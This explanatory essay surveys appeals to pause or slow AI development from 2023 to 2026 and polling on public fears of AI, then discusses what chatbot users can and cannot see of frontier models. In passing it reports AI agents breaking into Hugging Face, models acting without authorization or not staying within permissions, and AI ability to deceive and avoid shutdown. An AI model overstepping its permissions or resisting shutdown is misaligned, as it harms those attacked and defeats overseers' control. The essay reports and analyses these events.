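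Altman also criticized the letter, but for being imprecise rather than too mild. At an event at MIT in April 2023, he said that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). An earlier draft had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and Altman said that it was not and would not be "for some time". The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* also reports him saying that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out".

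If Altman was telling the truth, OpenAI could have observed the pause for some time without changing its plans. A threshold on new training would not have affected the work he considered risky, because that work used a model below the threshold. His remarks served his company's interests, since they implied that outsiders did not understand the technology well enough to restrict it. But Kapoor and Narayanan, who had no such interest, had made much the same point about software built around existing models.

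### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, asked some of the early signatories for their views. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to others connected with MIT, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

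Most of the signatories wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious, while others wanted regulators to act or the public to understand the technology better. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, expected regulators to have far more effect than a thousand signatures.

They worried mostly about what AI was already doing or might do soon. They mentioned convincing falsehoods, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, and the treatment of people who label data. Most brought up jobs, and very few mentioned the environment. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with present dangers first. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, disagreed. He thought it unsafe to build anything more powerful than GPT-4,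 and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to pursue such systems.

These answers suggest that not everyone who signed was afraid of AGI, but they do not show that the signatories were worried only about chatbots. Nearly all of them traced their concerns to developers' not understanding how their models worked, which is also part of the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, was troubled that a system may achieve exactly the objective it was given and produce a result nobody wanted. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, talked about fraud and unemployment, but also about a possible future where "you only have one shot at getting something right". Vardi doubted doomsday, but was among those who suggested regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear or biological weapons.

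The study was coursework that had not been peer-reviewed, and about three-quarters of the emails produced no contribution. People with mixed feelings may have been more willing to explain themselves than those who fully agreed with the letter. Still, the 37 replies are enough to show that signing was not a reliable sign of believing AGI was approaching. The public list of signatories also supports this, since it includes both Steve Omohundro, who had predicted that a chess robot would resist being unplugged, and Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models are reliable enough to count as general.

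### What happened to the pause

No major laboratory paused. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its Gemini models, and in December it claimed that the largest one beat GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

The companies' position resembled a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if they cooperated. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 3 points and a continued race at 2. Continuing while the rival pauses is worth 4, and pausing alone is worth 1. Whatever the rival does, continuing earns one point more, so both continue and get 2 instead of 3.

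Verification and penalties can change this. If a laboratory that breaks the agreement is certain to lose more than 1 point, pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other laboratory does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed 2 points. That is why FLI wanted a verifiable pause and mentioned governments. In 2023 no inspectors existed and no government had threatened a penalty.

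The example assumes that companies would prefer a joint pause. FLI believed they would, but some signers of its letter did not. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody with a chance to deliver AGI first would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatures and cited hearings in Congress, meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law as signs of success. But Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." Marcus said there had been many photo opportunities but no new laws, and that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up.

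Some of the letter's ideas reached governments. The letter had called for tracking large amounts of computing power, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other people had proposed such tracking before the letter, so it is hard to say how much credit belongs to FLI.

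### The extinction statement

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement contained hardly any more of the technical nuance that Altman had found missing from the letter.

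The statement was much easier for a company to sign because it gives an outcome to avoid without naming any model, capability or company, and without calling for anyone to stop doing anything. It is more explicit about extinction than the other appeals but gives the least detail about what should happen next. It also doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, so someone could sign it out of fear that terrorists would use an ordinary model to design a virus.

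Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control the technology. This criticism was especially strong because some of those people had signed the letter.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, asked for much more. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter. Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak signed both the statement and the pause letter. Other signatories of the statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the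 right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

FLI no longer used GPT-4 as a limit. By then, several companies had released stronger models, so a ban on exceeding it would have meant recalling products that people used every day. The new statement defines its target by what a system could do, and its preamble contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools" that could bring health and prosperity. Of all these appeals, the new statement draws the clearest distinction between superintelligence and products already in use. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, describes the alternative as controllable tools for specific problems in fields such as health and energy.

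Even here, not everyone made the distinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another signatory, asked in the same announcement whether AI needed to "groom our kids" and sell advertising, and said that this was what technology companies meant by superintelligence. Those are complaints about chatbots and social media. FLI's definition of superintelligence also shifted, from "essentially all cognitive tasks" in the preamble to "most cognitive tasks" in the announcement, which would cover a wider range of systems.

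Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support. The prohibition would stay in force even if scientists proved that a superintelligent system was safe, as long as most people still did not want it.

A ban on a capability also lacks the main advantage of the 2023 threshold. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre before a training run, but they can't observe superintelligence until someone has built it. To enforce the ban, a government would have to choose earlier warning signs, such as computing power above a set limit or certain dangerous abilities, as the Sanders–Casar bill does.

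### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the most recent major appeal, 1,134 employees of leading AI firms signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Within a few days, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, put the number of signatories at 1,324.

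They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement says society may need to "buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

They particularly fear that AI systems will design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which people who work on the systems present as a near-term problem. A system with a goal its developers did not intend might build that goal into its successor, with fewer people checking each step. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, made the possibility seem less remote.

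| Appeal | Target | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Models more powerful than GPT-4 | Stop training them for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction caused by AI | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks | Prohibit it until scientists and the public agree |
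| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI development | Build the means to slow it down if necessary |

None of these requests would take an existing chatbot off the market. They targeted first a model, then a capability, and then an activity, though different groups wrote them without a single plan. Targeting the activity is practical because a company can measure how much of its research is done by AI even before anyone has built a superintelligence. However, outsiders cannot easily see this without access to the company's records.

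The employees' request also addresses the problem that defeated the 2023 pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies' own experts increasingly expected to need a slowdown but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Altman, who had criticized the pause letter, said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down. Some experts told Nolan that they wanted an agreement like those on nuclear arms control, verified by inspections. Kapoor and Narayanan rejected a similar approach in 2023. Such an agreement is more plausible for a few enormous data centres than for every laptop that can run a language model.

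By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. Fortune (2026) reported that both were also said to be working on new, more powerful models. Each company chose its own temporary pause, without the outside verification that FLI had asked for.

A limit on automated AI development might affect the models that chatbots run on, even if it didn't restrict the chatbots themselves. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing most of the code added to the company's own software. Customers use Claude to draft emails, and Anthropic's engineers use it to help build its successors. To slow the development work without interfering with customers' use, inspectors would have to know what a company was doing with its model, which they could not determine from the model's name or size.

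## What opinion surveys show

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban it proposes, so public opinion has become part of the argument. Polls show that Americans are worried about AI and want it to develop more slowly. They are weaker evidence that people worry about chatbots and superintelligence separately, because most pollsters ask about "AI" without specifying a kind, and people who worry about one danger usually worry about the others.

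Two survey results would show that the public has distinct concerns about today's AI products and about systems that exceed human ability. First, people would answer questions about the two differently. Second, how much someone worried about one would only weakly predict how much they worried about the other. Comparing percentages is enough to check the first, but checking the second requires asking the same people about both.

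### Surveys about human-level and superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organized both the pause letter and the Statement, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read brief descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI", which correspond roughly to AGI and superintelligence. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. For expert-level AI, 57% gave one of these answers, with 40% wanting to wait for proof and 17% saying never. Only 5% wanted either developed as quickly as possible.

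The seven-point gap suggests that some people, but not many, consider superhuman AI the greater danger. If all 2,000 respondents answered both questions, the whole gap could come from 140 people who accept expert-level AI under current conditions but not superhuman AI. Both questions concern systems beyond today's chatbots, so the gap does not show whether people distinguish either kind from the products they use.

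FLI campaigns for the policy that most of its respondents chose, and it published the results in the same month as the Statement. The figures may still be accurate, but one of the answer options closely resembled the demand in the Statement. Waiting until something is proven safe also sounds sensible to almost anyone who isn't thinking about the possible downsides of delay.

Earlier surveys had not explained terms such as AGI and superintelligence. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the nonprofit Sentience Institute runs with nationally representative samples of US adults. In one wave, from May to July 2023, they asked 1,099 people how many years away several kinds of AI were. Among those who did not answer "never", the median answer was two years for AGI and five years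 for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

The median respondent expected AGI in two years, three years before human-level AI, which makes little sense under most definitions of AGI. The researchers defined "robots/AIs", "sentience" and "large language models" for respondents, but not AGI or superintelligence. Many people were probably guessing from the words, and some may have thought AGI meant something like ChatGPT. The two-year estimate more likely reflects the public's unfamiliarity with the term than a belief that machines would match people by 2025.

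In the same wave, 62.9% of respondents supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", a phrase that combines AGI with superintelligence. A larger share, 72.3%, wanted to ban robot-human hybrids, so some of the support for banning smarter-than-human AI may come from general unease about strange new technology.

### American polls in 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Three in ten adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% of adults said chatbots hurt it. But when Pew asked about the impact of AI on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive.

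Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 50 to expect AI to have a negative effect on society, by 48% to 37%, although younger people use chatbots more. This is some of the best evidence that people separate the product from the technology. They can find a chatbot useful at work and still expect AI to make society worse. But the question did not specify the kind of negative effect, so someone who answered "negative" might have been thinking of deepfakes or unemployment and never have heard of superintelligence.

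Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026. Interviewers described AI as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", and their examples included creating text and images. When asked "How concerned are you about AI", 80% of respondents answered "very" or "somewhat", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The description fits both chatbots and AGI, so those respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

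In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, which followed a summer of news about rogue AI agents, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The share who were "very concerned" was 38%, the same as the share very concerned about AI in general in March. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing the harm themselves.

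The news had little visible effect on what people expected in their own lives. In March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. This is weak evidence that people have two separate concerns, since reports of agents breaking into computer systems could frighten them about the future without changing their opinion of the chatbot on their phone. But most people may not have followed the news.

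CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast" and 27% said "about right", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In February, 63% of Pew's respondents said "too quickly", so opinion may have changed little between the two polls. They are not strictly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

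About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose, and many probably wanted both. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, described two fears that are not about generative AI. He told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*.

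### How the wording changes fear of extinction

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted by the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk.

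In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, the research company Ipsos asked members of its online panel to rate several risks from the growth of AI. One-third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC's report, which The Pulse of NH published as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | Date | Opinion counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
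| AIMS | May–July 2023 | Agrees that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 48% |
| AIMS | May–July 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% |
| YouGov | March 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Thinks it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Poll in The Express Tribune | September 2026 | Sees a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
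| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos | October 2026 | Sees a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The figures are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be "concerned" about it and call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely. The 73% and the 27% may therefore reflect much the same public opinion, although the polls also differ in date and sample.

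Headlines tend to omit these differences. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll, probably the one reported in The Express Tribune, on whether AI could destroy humanity. Its title calls the majority terrified, but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

None of the 2026 questions in the table mentioned AGI or superintelligence in their reported wording. The pollsters asked about "AI" or "future AI systems", so respondents had to imagine what kind of system could end humanity. Some may have pictured a machine with its own goals, and others a dictator with a fleet of drones.

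### Immediate and long-term worries

Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychology research and tools for reasoning, surveyed 403 US participants in October 2025. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes how they rated each of 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). All participants saw a short definition of each concern, including superintelligence.

Misinformation ranked first among concerns about AI, followed by scams and manipulation, AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, and job losses. Superintelligence ranked 13th. But immediate harms did not always rank higher. Autonomous weapons came sixth and handing over more and more control to AI came seventh, both ahead of plagiarism and discrimination. Superintelligence also ranked above two common complaints about generative AI, low-quality content and people's relationships with chatbots.

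The exact ranks are also uncertain, because only the top three concerns stood clearly above the bottom 12, and many neighbouring scores were too close to separate with a sample of this size. Concern about superintelligence still averaged above 2, the score for "somewhat concerned". Superintelligence may have scored lower because the survey defined it as a "hypothetical scenario" but described misinformation as something already happening.

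The Ipsos poll covered different risks but produced a similar order. In it, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Growing inequality followed at 54%, and extinction came last at 33%. People may rate extinction lowest because they consider it less probable, even if they think it would be by far the worst outcome. When asked how large a "risk" is, they have to decide for themselves how to combine probability and severity.

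Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which ranks AI alongside many other kinds of danger, questioned 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April 2026, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Corrupt government officials came first, as usual. AI harming the political process came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and AI hurting the economy came seventh, with 49.7%. Gazzetta notes that Chapman included questions specifically about AI for the first time in 2026, so the result cannot show a rise, although Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) presented it as AI climbing the ranks.

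Far fewer people raise loss of control as a concern when the survey question doesn't mention it. In 2025 Pew asked US adults to rate the risks of AI to society and explain their rating in their own words. Among the 57% who rated the risks high, the most common concern was the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), followed by inaccurate information (18%), loss of control (17%) and job losses (9%). Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, discussed these answers in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

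About 10% of adults (17% of the 57% who rated the risks high) brought up loss of control unprompted as a reason for their rating. Yam's example of this worry came from someone who thought laws would change too slowly to keep up with the technology, so not everyone in this group meant that a machine would escape. The most common answer does not fit neatly into either the chatbot worry or the superintelligence worry. A schoolteacher, for example, feared that children would stop learning to think for themselves, which could happen with today's chatbots and would probably get worse with better ones.

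### One concern or two

Travis M. also tested whether people who worry more about one of the 16 concerns tend to worry more about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain many answers. One trait accounted for about 50% of the variation. This suggests that people differ mainly in how much they worry about AI as a whole, and much less in which danger worries them.

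A smaller second division is still possible. Suppose eight of the concerns were about current products and eight about advanced AI, with correlations of 0.6 between concerns in the same group and 0.375 between concerns in different groups. The average correlation would still be 0.48, and the first factor would still account for about 51% of the variation. A second factor, separating the two groups, would account for about 14%. The public would then have two distinguishable but closely related concerns.

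A dominant factor can also come partly from the way people fill in questionnaires. Some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which makes answers on different subjects rise together. The study is therefore good evidence that the two concerns are related, but it cannot show exactly how closely. Repeating it with a larger sample and several questions on each kind of AI would help.

In these surveys, more people worry about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. Among Clearer Thinking's participants, 55% were highly concerned about the effect on society and 35% about the effect on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves than about society. In Pew's survey, 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% expected one on themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of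 employed people worried that it would make their own job obsolete.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar gap when it surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. Of these, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. The distinction between risks to society and risks to individuals does not match the one between superintelligence and chatbots. Misinformation and extinction are both dangers to society, while dependence on a chatbot harms the individual user.

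### Whether warnings about extinction crowd out other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that warnings about extinction leave less for bias or misinformation. Gebru, Bender and other critics of the 2023 pause letter feared something like this when they said that the letter distracted from present harms.

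Three experiments included a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. Participants then rated how much various risks worried them. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but it did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

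This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, because the experiments were large and the researchers assigned the headlines at random. It is weaker evidence about legislators, because they have limited time, whereas a participant can rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them. The experiments measured opinions just after people read a few headlines, so they did not measure the effect of years of coverage.

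In an experiment within its own study, Clearer Thinking gave 203 participants a longer description of each danger, with examples, and the other 200 only the short definition. The longer description of superintelligence included the end of all life on Earth. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on the four-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had stable views, since 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines could raise concern, but their participants had read about one kind of danger rather than all 16.

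### Concern and political priority

*The Argument*'s poll shows that voters can worry about AI without making it a priority. While 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two.

Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for people who do not see its effects in their own lives. He expects opinion to change quickly if the danger becomes real, and compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the industries already most exposed to AI.

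The article's title overstates the poll's findings by saying that a quarter of voters "don't care". With only two choices, someone struggling to pay the rent may pick the cost of living and health care and still be frightened of AI. A worker who fears losing a job to software may have chosen the economy. The question as reported also gave no date for extinction, so some voters may have been thinking of the distant future.

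Another possibility is that many people who call extinction "likely" do not firmly believe it. Answering a pollster commits them to nothing. People who expected AI to kill their children within ten years would presumably prioritize it over almost everything else. The poll cannot distinguish people who firmly hold the belief from those expressing a general dislike of AI.

Because of this low ranking, politicians may not gain many votes by passing AI safety standards, even popular ones. Quinnipiac found in September that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, but voters who agree with a policy may still choose a candidate because of something else. AI's place on the list may also have changed since the poll, which came before the summer's incidents.

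### Australia and Russia

Concern about AI extends beyond the United States. In a survey by the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, 65% of Australians said that the potential risks of AI outweighed its potential benefits to society. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that the figure was 64% in March and 52% in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before the summer of 2026. Respondents weighed risks against benefits without being asked about a specific kind of AI, so the survey measures their overall view of AI rather than their fear of any particular danger.

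The polling company Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia whether fears that AI could escape human control as it develops further were justified or exaggerated. The survey ran online from 3 to 6 November 2026, with a sample designed to represent the country by age, sex and region. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% called the fears definitely justified, 41% rather justified and 31% exaggerated. The first two figures add up to 59%, although the newspaper reports "more than 60%".

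The Russian question is better worded than those in many American polls because it offers both opinions instead of asking people to agree with one. But it doesn't specify how powerful the AI would have to be, so respondents may have been thinking of anything from a faulty self-driving car to superintelligence. In Russia, 68% of people over 60 considered the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30, whereas Pew and Ipsos found that younger Americans were more negative about AI. The questions differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat American opinion as typical.

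### What polls cannot show

People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, especially on subjects they haven't thought about much. In the AIMS survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems. These figures add up to 105.1%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both statements. A few of them may have meant that people would use AI under their control to destroy humanity, but others were probably just agreeing with whatever statement they were given.

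The same habit can inflate the apparent importance of an issue. In the AIMS survey, 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI was "one of the most important issues in the world today". Three years later, when *The Argument* let voters choose only two issues, 6% chose AI. The samples differed, but the main reason for the gap is surely that people can agree that any number of issues are important when they don't have to choose between them.

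Anthis and colleagues tried to test whether one-sided wording affected the answers. They repeated a YouGov question that gave the case for a six-month pause in AI development, and 69.1% supported the pause. They then asked a version framed from the critics' side, which received 65.9% support. The paper describes this result too briefly to show whether the 65.9% still supported the pause or supported the critics. The second reading would mean that about two-thirds agreed with each side in turn.

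Some people also form an opinion only when asked for one. When Pew asked US adults whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, a third said they were not sure. Yam compared this group to undecided voters, whose answers might change with the news. A poll without a "not sure" option pushes such people to choose a side, and their answers then look like settled views.

Some respondents may get their opinions about AI risk from films. Yam said that a notable share of the written answers about risk mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, both made decades before today's chatbots. Someone who remembers the murderous computer in *2001* can sincerely say that AI might escape control without knowing the argument about goals and shutdown. The fear could still be justified even if it came from a film, but a poll that counts it does not show that the public has considered the argument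 and been convinced by it.

Defining terms in a poll helps prevent confusion between superintelligence and chatbots, but only if respondents absorb the definition in the few seconds they spend reading it. Preventing that confusion may become harder in the United States, where the government now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. If a pollster asks in 2027 whether people want superintelligence banned, some respondents may think of a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, and others may think of the chatbot on a government website.

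## What the public can and cannot see

Before late 2022, most people had little chance to judge AI for themselves. It filtered their email, ranked their search results and ran voice assistants that handled simple commands. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023). Anyone with a browser could now question an advanced AI system and judge its answers.

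Many people now mean chatbots when they say AI. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. But the argument that superintelligence is dangerous is about systems that carry out long plans and resist correction, and a model has little opportunity to do either in a chat.

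### What a short conversation reveals

A user can learn in a few minutes that a chatbot handles ordinary language, gives some information about most subjects and can follow unusual instructions, but not how often it is wrong about things the user cannot check. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray in 2023 that the models were "misleadingly intelligent", good enough for companies to use them for critical tasks but less reliable than they seemed. He did not sign the pause letter, partly because he thought it neglected this danger. His colleague Padhraic Smyth, who did sign, said that researchers lacked the tools to work out what a trained model could do. Users had even less chance of finding out by chatting with it.

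A short conversation can also make a model look weaker than it is. Someone who asks for a recipe does not find out whether the same model could work on a large program for an hour. The failures people share online are not a random sample of a model's answers, and even a very low failure rate can supply many funny videos. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If each asked ten questions a week and only one answer in 10,000 was ridiculous, they would still get more than 900,000 ridiculous answers a week.

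### What most users miss

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy described two groups of people who were talking past each other about AI. One had tried a free chatbot some time ago and laughed at its mistakes. The other used the latest models, running as agents, for professional programming, mathematics and research. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he thought the first group was judging outdated models.

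Karpathy's example was ChatGPT's voice mode. People had filmed it failing a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where the answer is to drive because the car has to be there. Meanwhile, OpenAI's paid coding agent could spend an hour reorganizing an entire program. Willison (2026) noted that voice mode gave April 2024 as the end of its training data, which placed it in the GPT-4o generation. The model people were laughing at in the videos was therefore about two years behind the best.

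Few people pay for the stronger versions. OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers, or roughly one in 18 of ChatGPT's weekly users. New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February, although many people have access through an employer or university. At the time, free users of ChatGPT could send ten messages every five hours before the software moved them to a weaker model. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT, expects it to keep a free version but would not promise a free version of its likely successor, an agent that does tasks on its own.

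Some systems are unavailable even to people willing to pay. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners before releasing it more widely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June under US export controls, and Mythos 5 remained restricted to a small number of trusted organizations. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so although Axios calls Mythos the more powerful of the two, the difference is in what Anthropic lets each version do.

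Safeguards can hide an ability completely. In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A user who is refused can't tell whether the model could have done the task. The same restrictions can hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, that company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

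Companies also have models that no customer can try. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, the public could not see the behaviour most relevant to loss of control.

### How free and paid users judge AI

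If stronger products change people's minds about AI, paying users should judge it differently from free users. Direct evidence is hard to find, and the closest is a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 US adults in May 2026, published in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). The 18% who used AI several times a day answered most questions 20 to 40 percentage points differently from the public as a whole. For example, 44% of them would trust the head of an AI company over their member of Congress on AI regulation, compared with 26% of all adults.

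The Morning Consult poll divided people by how often they used AI, which is a poor guide to whether they paid for it. YouGov found that 16% of avid American users had an individual premium subscription, compared with 8% of AI users in general. But 86% of the avid users used free or basic versions. Many of the heavy users in the Morning Consult poll may therefore have been using the same products as everyone else, only more often.

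Cause and effect are also unclear, since people who already trust AI are likely to use it more. The poll's published questions were mostly about trust and behaviour, not about what AI can do. Its results came out on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* does group users by payment, and finds that those whose employers pay for AI are far more likely than free users to use it for work. That supports Karpathy's description of two groups doing different things with AI, but doesn't show that the groups disagree about how capable or dangerous it is.

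A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) tested what Americans knew about specific AI abilities. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. These abilities matter most to the argument about loss of control, and an ordinary chat rarely reveals either. The institute, which campaigns on the issue, decided which answers were correct.

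### "It makes silly mistakes, so it cannot be dangerous"

This inference works fairly well for people. Someone who can't work out that a car wash requires a car is unlikely to find a hidden flaw in a bank's software, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Language models, however, can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy.

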